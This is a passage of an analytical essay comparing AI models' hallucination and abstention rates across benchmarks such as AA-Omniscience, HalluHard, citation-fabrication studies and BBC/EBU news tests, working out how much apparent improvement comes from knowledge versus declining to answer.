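**OpenAI.** GPT-5.5 almost certainly has more factual knowledge than GPT-5. It got 57% of the questions right in April 2026, while GPT-5 got 39% when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, tying with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy. Skipped questions are very unlikely to explain the difference. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero at launch, so GPT-5 was wrong at least as often as it was right and skipped at most 22 questions per 100. To reach 57%, it would have needed to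 get at least 18 of those right, but it got no more than half right of the questions it tried. The size of the gain is less certain, because GPT-5 may have been among the models that Artificial Analysis used to select hard questions.

The next large change was an increase in abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points to 63%. Per 100 questions, Astra gave about 19 fewer wrong answers than Sol, with 4 more right answers and 15 more abstentions.

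Here the limits nearly settle whether knowledge improved. Sol declined so few questions that answering all of them correctly would have raised its score to only about 62%, while Astra scored 63% with 18% of the questions unanswered. The published figures are rounded, so a margin this small is not proof. But Sol would have had to get practically every skipped question right to match Astra, which is very unlikely.

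Model size is a poor explanation for Astra's abstention rate, even though Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol and so might be a larger model rather than a better-trained one. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol answered 62% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and abstained on 17%, nearly the same as Astra. These percentages are calculated from its hallucination rate of 54% and net score of 42.

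**Grok.** Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in April 2026, at 17%, but its accuracy was not among the figures that Jackson and colleagues highlighted. The rankings by net score still give an upper limit. Third place was 20, so Grok 4.20 scored at most 20, which with a 17% hallucination rate means an accuracy of no more than about 32%. Grok 4 got 39% right, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives it a net score of 1, so it got 38% wrong. The newer model therefore gave at least 21 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also at least 7 fewer right ones. The fall in the hallucination rate, from about 62% to 17%, does not show this loss of right answers.

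The net score for Claude's Opus models rose from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 10 for Opus 4.5 and 26 for Opus 4.7. It is impossible to tell from the net score alone which kinds of answers changed. The last 16-point gain could come from 16 wrong answers becoming abstentions, 16 abstentions becoming right answers, or 8 wrong answers becoming right ones.

For the larger Fable models, Jackson and colleagues report accuracy of 65% for Fable 5 and 67% for Fable 5.1 on a leaderboard from September 2026. Fable 5.1's net score was 43. Fable 5 was not in the top three, so its net score was no higher than 43 and at least 22% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. The newer model answered slightly more questions correctly, but there is no sign that it made fewer false statements. The leaderboard labels also list a fallback to another model (Opus 4.8 for Fable 5), so some answers may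 have come from a fallback model.

This arithmetic can also reveal errors. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) quotes June figures from Artificial Analysis of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 48% for Fable 5. The GPT-5.5 figure agrees with the table (37/43 = 86%). The Fable 5 figure would give that model a net score of about 48, higher than any model on the September leaderboard, so the June figures and the leaderboard must come from different runs or settings. The March page's figure of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus is a mistake, because the model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and with no wrong answers its net score would have been at least 42 instead of 4.8.

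### Gemini 4 Carbon and the revised test

Published reports disagree about the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google gave to selected users in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2%, while others give 11.4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) resolves the disagreement by showing that Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is 11% and that the 4% figure belongs to the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon.

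| Version 1.1 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

The hallucination rate nearly tripled from Argon to Carbon. But Carbon also gave 10 more right answers per 100 questions, compared with about 3 more wrong ones, so most users would still prefer it.

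This is weaker evidence of a gain in knowledge than it appears, because Carbon may simply have answered at a lower level of confidence. Argon was wrong on only 2 of the 50 questions it attempted, so it seems to have answered only when its confidence was very high. A model that cautious will also decline many questions it would probably have answered correctly. About four in five of Carbon's 13 extra answers were right, which could happen if Google had only lowered the required confidence from, say, 95% to 75%. A test that required both models to answer every question would separate the two explanations.

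Argon also shows why results from the two versions should not be mixed. Its hallucination rate was 15% on the original test and 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed (51% and 50%). Removing easy questions doesn't affect this measure, so it can't explain Argon's drop. Correcting faulty questions might, because they can cause a large share of the recorded errors for a model that makes few of its own. But if 6 in every 100 questions had been faulty, Astra's rate should have dropped a lot too. The new grader may treat Argon's replies differently, or Google may have updated the model between the tests.

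Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores were 2 points lower on average in the new version, with a median of 0.6. Argon's score rose by 4 points, so converting its old score by subtracting 2 would have given a result 6 points too low.

The most recent OpenAI result is worse on this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 1.1, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. This means that when GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have the right answer, it is more likely than its predecessor to give a wrong one. Whether it gives more wrong answers overall depends on its accuracy, but Artificial Analysis reports only that its accuracy ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2's. Its overall error rate fell only if the share of questions it didn't get right shrank by more than 15%, as it would if accuracy rose from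 63% to 69%.

Google's newest model cannot be placed in the series yet. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scores 1 point higher than Carbon on its general intelligence index, but that index combines nine tests and is only weak evidence of how often a model makes false statements.

### HalluHard and cited sources

AA-Omniscience uses short questions and gives models no web access. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to professional research. It starts conversations of several turns from 950 seed questions about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. The model has to cite a source in the text for each factual claim. A grading system then searches the web, fetches the full text of sources (including PDFs) and checks whether the cited material supports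 what the model wrote.

A claim can fail this test because its source doesn't exist or because the source doesn't support it. Web search should mostly prevent invented sources, since the model can cite a page it has just opened. Fan and colleagues found that citations to real sources that don't support the claim stayed common.

On HalluHard, the best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. OpenAI reported a false-claim rate of 0.8% for GPT-5.2, also with search. The two models were about the same age, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests. HalluHard uses difficult questions and counts an unsupported claim as a failure even if it is true.

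The 30% figure is a useful baseline, but it does not show a trend. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and several newer Claude models have followed. Comparing it with one of them would require using the same search tool and grader, and counting the claims each model made.

Conversations over several turns also make models harder to compare. Fan and colleagues found that the hallucination rate depends on the turn, and they describe early errors as cascading into later ones. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes in its first reply, that may explain some of its advantage in the third. Comparing first replies separately would remove this effect.

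### References, medicine and law

The clearest repeated test of fabricated references is slightly older than the other comparisons here. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics. The share of references to works that do not exist fell from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4.

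They also checked the real references for substantive errors, such as a wrong author or year, and found them in 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's. Putting the two results together gives the share of references that were both real and free of such errors:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no substantive error | 26% | 62% |
| Real, with an error | 19% | 20% |
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |

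Abstention cannot explain this change, because the test counts only references that the models gave. But the percentages alone do not rule out that part of GPT-4's gain came from sticking to famous works.

A medical study found a smaller difference between the same two models. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Mikaël Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to find the studies that published systematic reviews had included. They classed 55 of GPT-3.5's 139 references (40%) and 34 of GPT-4's 119 (29%) as hallucinated. If the references are treated as independent, the 11-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about ±11.5 points, so it could be due to chance. References for the same review are probably not independent, which would widen the interval.

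GPT-4 also gave 20 fewer references than GPT-3.5. It found 16 of the studies it was supposed to find, compared with 13 for GPT-3.5. So GPT-4 invented less, but both models were close to useless for a doctor who wanted a complete list.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Matthew Dahl and colleagues, 2024) tested models with specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. It found hallucination rates of 69% for GPT-3.5 and 58% for GPT-4. These rates alone don't show how much of the 11-point drop came from better answers and how much from declining to answer more often.

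Artificial Analysis now runs Harvey LAB-AA, a test of AI agents on 120 private legal tasks. It could become a useful series, but Artificial Analysis has already changed the rules. Version 1.1 uses three judges instead of one and checks each document for hallucinations against the source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. A model tested only on the old version could therefore score higher than a better model tested on the new one.

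All of these academic comparisons involve models that OpenAI has long since replaced. They are good evidence that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but they provide no evidence about the models that lawyers and doctors use today.

### News answers

In December 2024, the BBC tested four AI assistants on questions about the news, and its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a larger test with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. It found significant problems in 45% of answers, and Branding (2025) notes that the result held regardless of language or region.

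Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, although some of the questions differed between rounds. This is a better comparison than 51% to 45%, because the 45% figure covers answers from all participants.

Refusals do not explain the fall. In the second round the assistants declined only about 0.5% of more than 3,000 questions, so almost all of the 37% reflects what they wrote. (NewsGuard's audits, in which non-responses also fell to zero, showed false claims rising over roughly the same period, but those prompts were built around falsehoods.)

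"Significant problems" is a much broader category than fabrication because it includes missing or misleading sources, opinion presented as fact and lack of context. Major problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers in the second round. The assistants also search the web, so an improvement might come from the model, the search engine or the news sites they can read.

### Tests on which newer models did no better

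*HalluWorld* (2026) compares a model's statements with a world whose true state the testers know completely. In one part, that world is a grid described in text. On the 12 hardest combinations of level and text format, o3 had a hallucination rate of 15.5% and GPT-5.5, released a year later, had 17.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 17.8% with extended reasoning and 19.5% without it.

This is not good evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse than o3. GPT-5.5 had the lower rate on five of the twelve combinations, the higher rate on five, and the same rate on two. The difference, paired by combination, is 1.6 points with a standard error of about 3. All of o3's lead comes from two versions of a single level. On the other ten combinations, GPT-5.5 was ahead by about 2 points on average.

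The choice of levels may also hide progress. A combination counted as hard only if at least five models hallucinated on 20% or more of it, so the subset leaves out anything that only a few older models failed on. Still, there is no clear gain here like the one on AA-Omniscience. That makes some sense, because the prompt contains everything the model needs, and knowing more facts about the real world does not help it read a grid.

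A newer model can also be less useful than its predecessor without making more false statements. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis found that the newer model was more likely to leave out key facts. A hallucination rate would not capture these omissions and might even improve.

### What developers publish

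Anthropic comes closest to reporting what a reader needs. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for both that model and Mythos 5, and gives net scores with error bars.

OpenAI used to publish something similar. Its April 2025 system card for o3 gave enough figures to work out all three shares for old and new models. The GPT-6 Astra card instead reports error rates on user-flagged conversations. A response that says "I don't know" contains no factual error, so more abstention could account for any share of Astra's improvement on that measure, or of the fall from 12.2% to 4.2% in the launch post. Results on AA-Omniscience suggest that much of the improvement did come from abstention.

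Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave error rates for search and memory, but didn't separate wrong answers from missing ones. Even less information is available for Gemini 4 Neon. According to *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the model had the lowest fabrication rate of any Gemini model in internal tests of Antigravity, Google's coding tool. This claim can't be adjusted without the rates or the number of attempts.

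Outside rankings may push developers to make models that decline more questions. Artificial Analysis' general index now gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get all 5 of the hallucination points. Under this formula, Gemini 4 Carbon gains 1 point over Argon for its extra right answers and loses 0.35 for its higher hallucination rate, so Carbon, which answers more questions, still scores higher on this component.

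### The series side by side

Figures in the second column are AA hallucination rates unless the row names another measure.

| Series | Apparent change | Adjustment possible | Adjusted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | 88% → 88% | Three shares, with limits for skipped questions | More knowledge, no more restraint |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 88% → 50% | Three shares | Restraint, at almost no cost in right answers |
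| Gemini 3.1 Pro → 4 Argon | 50% → 15% | Three shares | Restraint, with 5 fewer right answers per 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon → Carbon (v1.1) | 4% → 11% | Three shares | 10 more right answers per 100, from knowledge or less caution |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | Accuracy 39% → 57% | Limits for skipped questions | More knowledge; question selection may inflate the gain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 92% → 51% | Three shares, with limits | Mostly restraint, probably some knowledge |
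| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra (v1.1) | 50% → 59% | None without exact accuracy | Less restraint; overall error rate unknown |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.20 | 62% → 17% | Limits from net scores | Restraint, with at least 7 fewer right answers per 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 → 5.1 | Accuracy 65% → 67% | Limits from net scores | Slightly more right answers, no sign of fewer wrong ones |
| o4-mini → GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | Overall error rate 77% → 21% | Forced answers | Nearly all restraint |
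| o3 → gpt-5-thinking, ChatGPT prompts | Answers with a major error 22% → 4.8% | Number of claims | Mostly fewer errors per claim; abstention unknown |
| NewsGuard, August 2024 → August 2025 | False claims repeated 18% → 35% | Non-responses | Over half from answering more; the rest from worse answers or harder claims |
| BBC and EBU news tests | Answers with significant problems 51% → 45% | BBC answers only (51% → 37%) | Better answers, not more refusals; questions and search changed |
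| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4, literature reviews | Fabricated references 55% → 18% | Errors in real references | Far more correct references; may cite safer works |
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4, medical references | Hallucinated references 40% → 29% | Sampling error | Possibly chance |
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4, court cases | Hallucination rate 69% → 58% | None without abstentions | Knowledge and restraint not separable |
| o3 → GPT-5.5, HalluWorld hard subset | Hallucination rate 15.5% → 17.1% | Pairing by level | No detectable change |
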